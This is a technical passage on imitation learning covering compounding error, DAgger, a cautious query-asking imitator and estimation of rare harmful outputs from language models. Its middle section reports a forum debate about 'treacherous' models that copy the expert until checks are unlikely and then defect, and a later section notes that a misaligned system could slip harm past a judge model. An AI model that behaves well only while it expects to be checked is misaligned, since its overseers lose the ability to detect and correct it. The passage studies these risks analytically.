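It would be natural to expect little trouble if the system is stable in both ways and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove otherwise in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They construct a family of such systems in which n episodes are enough to learn the expert's actions to within about εₙ on the expert's states. Yet for any training method that returns a smooth deterministic policy, some system in the family makes the expected loss in use at least a constant times

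the smaller of 1.05ᵀ·εₙ and a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

At T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 131, similar to T. It overtakes T² after about 220 steps, and at 300 steps it is 2.3 million. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, even if the method also knows the reward. The result is a worst case over constructed systems, so it does not show how often real machines behave this way.

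### How copying destabilises a stable system

The proof centres on two small systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. The state is two numbers, p and q, and the action is two more, u and v. For one choice of the constants in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, the systems and their experts are as follows.

| | Next p | Next q | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
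| System 1 | 1.5p + 0.75q + u | −0.75p + v | −1.5p − 0.75q | 0.75p |
| System 2 | −0.875p + 0.75q + u | v | 0.875p − 0.75q | 0 |

If u and v are always zero, both systems settle to p = q = 0. Each expert brings its own system to zero in a single step. In the recordings, p is always zero, and both experts then choose u = −0.75q and v = 0. No amount of such data shows how the expert would respond if p were not zero.

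A smooth learner that copies the recorded behaviour must use roughly u = a·p − 0.75q near zero, for some number a. The next value of p is then (1.5 + a)·p in system 1 and (a − 0.875)·p in system 2. These two multipliers differ by 2.375, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. Setting a = −0.3125 makes the larger multiplier as small as possible in size, but p still grows in size by a factor of about 1.19 per step in both systems. An initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1 within 41 steps.

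System 1 is stable when left alone because q feeds back into p and damps it. The expert's recorded action cancels this feedback, so a learner that copies the action cancels it too. The expert replaces the damping with its own response to p, but the learner has never seen that response.

Simchowitz and colleagues create the initial error by adding a separate region of starting states in which the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The learner can only approximate this curve, and its small mistake there makes p slightly different from zero. Rounding the actions to a finite set does not avoid the problem. If rounding to the nearest 0.01 shifts p by 0.005, the same growth takes p to 1 in about 31 steps.

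The paper's experiments used a version of this construction. In one training run with episodes of 32 steps, the error on held-out recordings fell while the learner's error in use rose. Random actions eventually did better than any learned policy that chose one action at a time, because they left the system's own stability intact. Anyone relying on held-out error would have kept training and made this learner worse.

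The result is stronger if the system is unstable in open loop. For some families, every policy, including those that randomise or remember the past, then has a loss of at least order 2ᵀ·εₙ, up to a ceiling. The proof requires the number of state variables to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T.

The growth disappears if the learner's own closed loop is stable. Suppose that the reward at each step changes by at most 1 point per unit of distance, and that the learner's action changes by at most L units per unit change of state. The expected loss is then at most

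K·(2 + L)/(1 − r) × (total distance between the learner's actions and the expert's on the expert's states).

With K = 2, r = 0.9 and L = 1, the multiplier is 60, so keeping the loss within 1 point over 100 steps allows an average distance of at most about 0.00017 per step. But K and r here describe the learner acting in the environment, so tests on the expert's recordings cannot measure them. Someone who knew the environment's dynamics could restrict training to policies that keep the environment stable.

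### Policies and recordings that avoid the growth

The exponential result for stable systems covers policies that are smooth, look only at the current state and add no noise that depends on that state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of these conditions can defeat their construction. They illustrate this with a single number x that becomes either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, where the learner doesn't know which. (The multiplier can be any known number above 1.)

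A policy that alternates between u = −1.05x and u = 1.05x reaches zero within two steps, since one of the two is right. A policy with memory can work out the sign from its first move. Choosing between the two actions by a coin flip also succeeds eventually, but each wrong choice more than doubles x. A deterministic policy can get the same effect by switching between the actions according to the size of x, although such a policy changes abruptly near zero.

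These policies are designed for one toy system. Action chunking is a more general remedy that robotics engineers already use. The learner looks at the state, predicts several actions and carries them all out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent error from growing exponentially when the system is stable in open loop.

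The two systems in the table illustrate this. Suppose the learner has picked the wrong expert and plans each chunk by simulating that expert in the wrong system. Its first action is wrong and multiplies p by 2.375. The simulation then predicts a state of zero, so the remaining planned actions are zero and the real system evolves under its own stable dynamics. The error can reach about 3.2 times its initial size, but after 12 steps it is at most 86% of its initial size, whichever system is the real one. Chunks of 12 steps therefore make the error shrink over time, whereas a learner that copied the wrong expert and observed the state at every step would multiply p by 2.375 each time.

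Many robots meet the stability condition because the learner issues only target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. They trained models on 100 demonstrations to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions at a time, then varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. The success rate rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly more than one action at a time. These models received the full state, so the benefit was not due to information missing from the robot's inputs, which is how engineers often explain it.

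When the system may be unstable in open loop, the engineers have to change how they record the expert. In noise injection, they add a small random disturbance to the action the expert carries out, but record the action it intended. The recordings then include states slightly off the expert's usual path, along with the expert's corrections. In the two-number example, a disturbance that moves p to 0.01 makes one expert add −0.015 to u and the other add 0.00875, so the learner can tell which system it is in. This differs from imitating an expert whose recorded actions contain slips, because the recorded actions here don't include the disturbance.

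Simchowitz and colleagues had proved that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's closed loop is stable and its states are spread out enough. The later work shows that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, can be enough even if it doesn't explore every direction of the state space, because the errors most likely to grow are in directions the noise reaches. The engineers don't have to alternate between training and querying the expert, although asking it to label the states the learner visits is another way to get corrections.

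In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise improved the learner significantly and made it perform as well as methods that do alternate in this way. In Humanoid, which simulates a human-like body, noise injection was more reliable than those methods, although the published chart has no error bars. On the tool-hanging task, noise also helped models trained on only 50 demonstrations. To use noise injection, the engineers in the worked example would have to record at least some new episodes with an expert that can safely tolerate the disturbances.

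### Signs of each problem

A training loss that levels off above its known floor is a sign of misspecification. The floor is zero for a deterministic expert. In the warning-light example, the log loss would level off at about 0.0079 nats per step, unless the network memorised the steps at which the light came on. Held-out loss is therefore more reliable. If the expert is a program that reports its probabilities, the engineers can calculate the floor from them. Nobody knows the floor for text by human authors, so a high loss alone is not evidence of misspecification there.

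Poor optimisation and recording faults can also keep the loss high. If training for longer or with different settings lowers the loss, the class was not the limit, but it probably was if only a larger network or an extra input helps. If the expert is deterministic, the engineers can also check directly for missing inputs by searching the recordings for steps where the network receives identical inputs but the expert acts differently. Unless the recording is faulty, one such pair of steps proves that no network with those inputs can match the expert everywhere.

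With continuous actions, the warning sign is an error that grows with the horizon when the learner acts by itself, while its error on held-out recordings stays flat. The engineers can start the learner and the expert from the same states in a simulator, under the same conditions, and plot the distance between them on a logarithmic scale at each step. Exponential growth appears as a rising straight line, while a learner that recovers from its errors produces a curve that levels off. These runs are also a better guide than held-out error for deciding when to stop training.

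These runs have to be as long as the episodes in which the engineers will use the learner. An error that starts at 0.001 and grows by 5% per step is only 0.004 after 30 steps, but it passes 1 after 142.

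## Collecting expert labels on the learner's own states

The linear bound μTε′ depends on the learner's error on its own states, which the engineers can't measure from the expert's recordings. They have to run episodes with the learner and ask the expert what it would have done in the same states.

### Measuring the error where the learner acts

Suppose that after training, the engineers run the learner for 300 episodes, pick one random step from each, and have the expert label those 300 states. The expert and the learner disagree at such a step with probability ε′, so Langford's binomial calculation applies. If they agree on all 300 states, ε′ is at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, and with μ = 1 the expected loss is at most 1 point. The same bound on expected loss requires 3,000 labels with μ = 10 and 30,000 with μ = 100.

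This test can also pass good learners that the whole-episode test would reject. For example, a learner that errs independently at 0.5% of steps disagrees with the expert at least once in 39% of episodes, so the bound R·ρ allows a loss of 39 points. With μ = 1, the linear bound allows only half a point. If the engineers label 2,550 of the learner's states and accept up to 17 disagreements, this learner passes about 90% of the time.

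The engineers still need to know μ, and they can't get it from the labels, because 300 correct answers are no evidence of how much harm a wrong action would have done. As Ross and colleagues state the theorem, μ has to cover every action in every state that the learner can reach. Someone who understands the environment may be able to argue for a value.

### DAgger

If the learner fails the test, the new labels show what it should have done, so the engineers can train on them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

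1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy for some episodes.
3. Have the expert label every state that the policy reached with the action it would have taken there.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

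In the early rounds, the engineers can let the expert choose some of the actions, because a poor policy may reach states that a better one would never visit.

In the three-state example, the cloned learner got stuck in state 2 in 1% of episodes. If the engineers run it for 300 episodes, there is a 95% chance that it reaches state 2 at least once. The expert then labels that state, and the next policy, trained on that label, returns from it. Even if this policy still takes the wrong turn 1% of the time, each wrong turn loses 1 point instead of 100, so the expected loss falls from 1 point to 0.01.

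### From regret to a bound on the error

Retraining changes which states the policy reaches, so the new policy can fix old errors but make others in different states. Ross and colleagues address this with online learning, the theory of making a series of choices when the loss function can change after each one.

Write πᵢ for the policy in round i, and Lᵢ(π) for the probability that a policy π disagrees with the expert in the states that πᵢ reaches. The average regret after N rounds is

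γ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(πᵢ) − (the smallest value, over π in Π, of (1/N) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(π)).

The first term is the average error of the policies, with each policy measured on its own states. The second, which we call ε_pool, is the error of the single policy that does best on the pooled states from all rounds. A training method is "no-regret" if γ shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the sequence of loss functions.

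The bound follows by rearranging the definition. The average own-state error equals ε_pool + γ, and at least one of the policies must be no worse than the average. For that policy,

ε′ ≤ ε_pool + γ, and so expected loss ≤ μT·(ε_pool + γ).

Lᵢ(πᵢ) already measures error on the learner's own states, so the argument doesn't need to convert an error on the expert's states into one on the learner's. If some policy in the class errs on 0.5% of the pooled states and the regret has fallen to 0.2%, then ε′ is at most 0.007, and with μ = 1 the loss is at most 0.7 points.

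In practice the engineers see only m episodes per round. If ε_pool and γ now refer to the labels they collected, then with probability at least 1 − δ some policy in the sequence satisfies

ε′ ≤ ε_pool + γ + √( 2·ln(1/δ) / (mN) ).

The square-root term is the same as in progressive validation, about 0.024 for 10,000 episodes. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 60,000. Letting the expert choose some of the actions adds another term, which shrinks over the rounds.

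The sum ε_pool + γ is the average of the policies' scores on their own new batches before training on them. The engineers can therefore compute it after the run without proving anything about their training method. With a no-regret theorem, they also know before the run that the average will approach ε_pool. To certify a single policy, they would do better to test it on 300 fresh states from its own runs than to use a bound that covers the whole sequence.

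### What the guarantee still assumes

Some policy in the class must do well on the pooled states. If the class contains a deterministic expert, ε_pool is zero. But ε_pool stays near 0.001, however many labels the expert provides, if the expert reacts to a warning light that isn't in the network's input. The pool also includes strange states that only the early policies reached, and fitting them may make a small network less accurate in ordinary states.

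Because the method lets imperfect policies act, the environment must be restartable and mistakes during training must be tolerable. The expert must also be available to answer, and its answers must be right in situations it would never have reached by itself. Even in a task as simple as modular addition, a standard method of this kind failed in an experiment by Sriraman and colleagues because the expert's answers contained errors.

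The remaining assumption is that training has no regret. Retraining on all the data so far is an online method known as "follow the leader", which has no regret when the loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters. Without convexity it can fail. Suppose the class contains only two policies. Policy A drifts left, policy B drifts right, and each errs at 10% of the states it reaches but would be correct on the other's states. Whichever policy has run more often has more errors on the pooled data, so training keeps switching between them, and the policy being run always errs at 10% of its states. Either policy alone errs on only about 5% of the pooled data, so the average regret stays at about 5 percentage points however long training continues.

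The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, and there is no general proof that retraining one has no regret. Li and Zhang (2024) explain in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* that earlier efficient methods that allow for a misspecified class need either a convex loss or one of a few special classes, such as linear policies. Their own algorithm works for any class, but it needs a procedure that always finds the policy with the fewest disagreements on a given data set. It also needs a source of sample states that supplies each state at no less than a fixed fraction of the rate at which any policy in the class visits it. Gradient descent on a network does not guarantee the first, and it is hard to see how the engineers would get the second for every policy that a million parameters can express.

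### When the extra labels are worth having

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game. As in Bagnell's example, adding more of the expert's recordings did not improve cloning. Each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 images, labelled by a person. The kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states and later policies learned to get out.

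The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where an earlier prediction affects the program's later inputs only by supplying the previous letter. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. All three experiments used linear policies, so they provide little evidence about whether the regret stays low for deep networks.

Interaction can help more when the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares problems in which the policy class is misspecified. If the expert needs k steps to recover, cloning can lose on the order of T²ε, while DAgger loses on the order of kTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and k = 5, and ignoring constants, cloning can lose 10 points and DAgger loses half a point. If mistakes are permanent, every method can lose 10 points.

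The unit of cost matters as well. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, where Li and Zhang count labelled states instead of episodes, their algorithm STAGGER runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the episode, asks the expert about it, and updates the policy immediately. If the class contains the deterministic expert, then after N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

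expected loss ≤ μT·(ln|Π| + 2·ln(1/δ)) / N.

For a class of 140 bits and μ = 1, keeping the loss to at most 1 point takes about 10,300 labels. The whole-episode bound for cloning needed 10,000 episodes, or a million labelled steps. STAGGER needs about as many episodes, but the expert labels only one state in each. For the engineers' network, the requirement falls from 55 billion labels to 555 million, which is still too many to collect.

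Answering a question usually takes the expert more effort than recording one more step, because the expert has to consider a situation that it isn't acting in. If answering takes C times as much effort, asking is the better choice in Li and Zhang's comparison when C is well below R/μ. In the worked example, R/μ is 100 if a mistake loses at most 1 point, but only 2 if it can lose 50.

Li and Zhang's experiments on four simulated robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps, showed smaller savings in labels. STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several tasks, but its advantage was small on the easier ones. They also describe a hybrid for engineers who already have recordings. It first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then collects expert labels on the learner's own states. The hybrid did better than either source of labels alone on some of the simulated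 tasks, for some values of C.

### An imitator for environments that never restart

DAgger needs episodes in which mistakes don't matter much. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an imitator that takes over a sales representative's emails. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would cover everything that clients want. Their imitator therefore learns while it works, in a single endless run, and queries the expert when it is unsure.

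The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the expert, which can be infinite, and a prior weight for each. The candidates could be all programs that run within a certain time limit, for example, with shorter programs getting more weight. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the expert itself acted. A model that gave the expert's action a high probability gains weight relative to the others.
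2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above them.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the expert to choose.

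Suppose there are two top models. One gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If one model gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, the imitator always asks.

As long as the true expert is among the top models, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given action by itself than the expert is to choose it, so it never chooses an action by itself that the expert would never take.

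### What the theorems bound

The theorems require the true expert's prior weight, w, to be above zero, so the list of models must contain the expert exactly. The true expert stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. But nobody knows w in advance, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it.

Lowering α makes the imitator safer but means that it asks more. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, the expected value of Σₜ θₜ³ over the whole endless run is at most

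A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking, θₜ, must tend to zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Another theorem shows that if an event would have been very unlikely with the expert in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action. Unlike the bounds based on lost reward, this theorem doesn't require a limit on how bad the event could be, so it suits irreversible disasters.

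The bounds are far too weak to use. Suppose there are two actions, w is 0.01, which is very generous, and α is 0.0005, so that the true expert stays among the top models with 95% probability. The limit on the sum of cubes is then about 39 trillion, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 39 trillion steps. For a run of 100 steps, the theorem on unlikely events gives a useful bound only for events whose probability under the expert is below about 1 in 10 to the power 316,000. Cohen and colleagues think that better bounds may exist. With α set at a fixed fraction of w, their limit on asking grows with the fourth power of 1/w.

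In a toy simulation, the imitator queried the expert far less often than the theorem's limit allows. The expert works for a travel agency with three clients and answers four yes-or-no questions about each restaurant they want, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the expert says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible experts. A client quits on seeing strong evidence that the answers don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the expert about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests at three steps in eight, so the imitator queried the expert on roughly 4% of requests. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries.

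This set of models is easy to learn from because each expert answer is evidence about four of the twelve unknown probabilities, and no model in the set matches the expert for a long time and then diverges.

### How many questions the imitator might have to ask

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the opposite case in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the paper. Suppose an imitator faces N decisions and gives equal weight to N models of a deterministic expert, only one of which is correct. At all but one of the decisions, a single wrong model predicts a different action from the rest, a different one each time. At the remaining decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct model predicts another. The imitator cannot distinguish that decision from the others, so it has to ask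 the expert whenever one model differs from the rest.

With a million models, this means about a million questions. An imitator that followed the majority would make at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. But one of those mistakes could be the catastrophe. Avoiding it takes a number of questions that grows with 1/w, while the majority's mistakes grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano suggested that w for a realistic model of a person could be below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, in which case the imitator would never stop asking.

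Michael Cohen accepted that the example was valid but doubted that real models would behave like this from the start. Most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things, so an early answer from the expert should eliminate a large share of them. The number of questions in this phase therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The bad phase begins when the remaining models all predict the expert well and differ only in when they will depart from it. By then the number of questions depends on the weight of these "treacherous" models relative to the true one, rather than on the original w. Cohen also expected many of them to depart at the same moments, since some decisions matter more than others, so a single question would eliminate several.

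Christiano replied that if the argument relies on the early phase, a theorem should cover that phase. He also thought that a competent treacherous model would avoid departing from the expert's behaviour whenever the imitator was likely to ask the expert. The two also disagreed about the models' relative weights. Cohen thought that treacherous models would usually need longer programs, because they have to compute both what the expert would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a treacherous program could use a more compact description of the expert than the intended model does. Among models a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended one needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, the imitator could then need to ask 2^100 questions.

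Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule under which the imitator asks the expert less often. It assumes a deterministic expert, two possible actions, a true model with weight at least w, and harmful models whose total weight is at most b. The imitator adds up the weight behind each action, counting only models that have never been wrong. If one action leads by more than b, or no remaining model supports the other, the imitator takes that action, and otherwise it asks the expert. A lead of more than b is safe because the action would still win if all the harmful models were excluded, assuming that any vote among harmless models is safe.

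While the total remaining weight is much larger than b, the imitator asks only when the vote is nearly even, so each answer removes about half of the weight. Reducing the weight to around b therefore takes about log₂(1/b) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one model of weight w or more, so the imitator asks at most about b/w more questions. If w is one in a million and b is one in a thousand, the total is about 1,010 questions instead of a million. If b is one in 100,000 and w is unchanged, the total is about 27.

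Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for deterministic experts, and expected the number to grow with (b/w)² for experts that randomise. The size of b/w remains an open question. He gave a significant probability to b/w being 2^100 or more, whereas Kosoy was more optimistic. Nobody has measured b/w for any real learning system, so the sketch shows what the number of questions depends on, but not whether that number is small enough to be practical.

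Applying either method to neural networks is harder still, because training normally produces one network rather than a weighted list of all the plausible ones. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking the expert when the networks disagree. Another participant objected that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. In the warning-light example, if the engineers trained 20 networks without the light as an input, all 20 would confidently choose the usual action when it came on, and the expert would not be consulted.

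## Checking for rare errors and changed conditions

Suppose that the warning light comes on at only one step in a million, again regardless of what has happened before. The learner copies the expert perfectly while the light is off and always chooses wrongly when it is on. Its per-step error is 0.000001, a hundredth of the engineers' target, and its chance of agreeing with the expert on 30,000 independent states is

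(1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

Over a billion decisions in the expert's states, it will make about 1,000 errors.

The certificate from such a test is still correct, because the true error is below its limit of 0.0001. But the engineers would need about 3 million independent states to have a 95% chance of seeing the light at least once. A better theorem could not reduce this number, because a learner with the fault and one without it give identical results on any test in which the light stays off. The recordings may not help either, since there is a 37% chance that the light never came on in the million recorded steps.

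### Weighting errors by their cost

A count of errors doesn't reflect what each one costs, so the engineers might want to bound the expected cost instead. The bounds for averages then need a known upper limit on the loss. If no error can cost more than C, and the learner makes no costly error in m independent tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected cost ≤ C·ln(1/δ)/m.

The whole-episode bound R·ρ already has this form, with R = 100 points as the largest possible loss. But suppose a wrong action while the light is on destroys equipment worth a million points. The light comes on in about 1 episode in 10,000, so the learner loses an average of about 100 points per episode, yet it has a 97% chance of passing the test of 300 episodes. If it passes and the engineers have kept C at 100, they will wrongly certify an average loss of at most 1 point. With the correct C, the bound from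 the same test is 10,000 points, which is valid but useless. The engineers would need 3 million error-free episodes to bring it down to 1 point.

If the loss from an error has no upper limit, no number of error-free tests can bound the expected loss. For any number of tests m, a learner that errs with probability 1/(100m) passes them all about 99% of the time, and its errors could cause any amount of loss. Some bounds replace the maximum loss with an assumption about how quickly extreme losses become rare, but the engineers would have to justify that assumption for events they have never seen.

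Testing a known danger separately takes far fewer tests. If the engineers can switch the light on themselves, 300 error-free tests with it on limit the error in that situation to 1%. Since the light comes on in 1 episode in 10,000, the expected loss from it is then at most 0.0001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1 point per episode. This method requires knowing how often the light comes on and testing it in states like those where it would come on naturally, and it doesn't address dangers that nobody has thought of.

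### Estimating failure rates too small to observe

Importance sampling is a more general way to concentrate tests where failures are likely. Testers draw inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the original distribution p, then correct for the change:

Pr[failure] = the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of (p(x)/q(x)) · (1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0).

Suppose the light is on in 10% of the inputs from q. Each failure then counts as 0.00001 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of about 0.000001, with a standard error of about 10% of that. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million inputs for the same precision. But testers who don't know about the light have to search for inputs that cause failures, and if they find none, their estimate is zero.

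Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a network rank a particular token highest. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the network only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

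Two of the methods used importance sampling. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without searching for failures. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so 65,000 records give over 4 billion artificial ones. The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For example, if a failure occurs whenever two signals appear together, and each signal appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, assuming independence gives a failure rate of one in 100 million. If the signals always appear together, the true rate is one in 10,000.

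Importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were systematically too high.

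Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, where a tenth of the samples at each stage reach the next. A few hundred samples per stage are then enough for a rough estimate. They apply this to the network's internal activity, using a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. The method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution, and QLD did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An estimator that tends to overestimate may therefore be the better choice for a safety check.

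These experiments used very small networks, artificial inputs with independently drawn tokens, and single-token failures. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or interaction with the world. They still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs that cause a failure. For example, if a network outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

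### Rare outputs from a fixed query

Language models usually choose their tokens at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

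To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity, sampled from that version, and reweighted the answers. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

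Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which none of these samples was harmful. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for rates much below one in 10,000, although some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge misses.

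Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version by shifting computation towards answers that look more likely to become harmful while the original model is writing them. Suppose the model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and its internal activity suggests that one may turn out harmful. The algorithm could replace that one with 50 copies of weight 0.0002 and reduce the other 99 to 50 answers of weight 0.0198. If 5 of the copies become harmful and nothing else does, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the algorithm groups the partial answers. Poor grouping only makes it more variable.

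An unbiased estimate can still fall far below the true probability, so it is not an upper limit. A method that returns zero in 99% of runs and 100 times the true probability in the rest is unbiased, but anyone who runs it once will probably conclude that failures never happen. Markov's inequality does give a lower limit on the true probability, which is above δ times the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. These methods can therefore show more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) describe the analysis of rare events in such models as "still in its infancy".

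### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be among far more queries than anyone has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Let p(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

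−ln p(n) = K·n^(−β),

and fits K and β to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose p(n) is 10⁻⁶ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern, but ten queries can't establish that it continues. Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from 2024 and test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. Their forecasts for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were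 too low. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too much computation.

Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with extreme value theory and reported reliable predictions for unseen queries. They used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting queries to the test set. If they split individual paraphrases, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the remaining data. In that case, the result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

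### When the conditions change

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Every bound on the learner's error makes a similar assumption. The learner's own mistakes can make this assumption false, and so can changes in the world. For example, if a fault elsewhere in the machine makes the warning light come on at one step in a thousand, the learner's error rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, ten times the target, even though the learner hasn't changed.

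Bounds for changed conditions add a distance between the old distribution P and the new one Q. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which limits how much the probability of any set of states can change. The states where the learner disagrees with the expert form one such set, so if the expert's rule has not changed,

error under Q ≤ error under P + TV(P, Q).

If 1% of the states in use are of a kind absent from the recordings, the distance is at least 0.01, which is a hundred times the error the engineers can tolerate. The bound is pessimistic, because the learner may handle the new states well, but the engineers cannot tell from the recordings whether it does.

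The distance is also hard to estimate. Two sets of camera images from the same road will have almost no image in common, so comparing them image by image would suggest the maximum distance even if nothing had changed. The engineers could instead train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it succeeds on images it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ. But a better classifier might succeed where this one fails, so the test gives only a lower limit on the distance, and the bound requires an upper limit.

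A standard refinement of the distance considers only sets of states on which two policies in the class disagree. Engineers can estimate this smaller distance from unlabelled states if the class is simple enough. But the bound then has an extra term, the combined error of the best single policy under both sets of conditions. They cannot estimate this term without the expert's labels from the new conditions, and if they have those labels, they can test the learner on them directly and don't need the distance.

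Another bound uses the ratio of the two distributions. If no state is more than w times as common under the new distribution as under P, the new error is at most w times the old one. This bound suits small errors better than one that adds a distance between the distributions, but w is infinite if the new distribution includes any kind of state that never occurred under P.

Even a careful attempt to reproduce the old conditions can fail. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but sampling error on ImageNet's original 50,000 test images is under half a point. Models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones, which suggests that overuse of the old test set was not the main cause. In 2020 Logan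 Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

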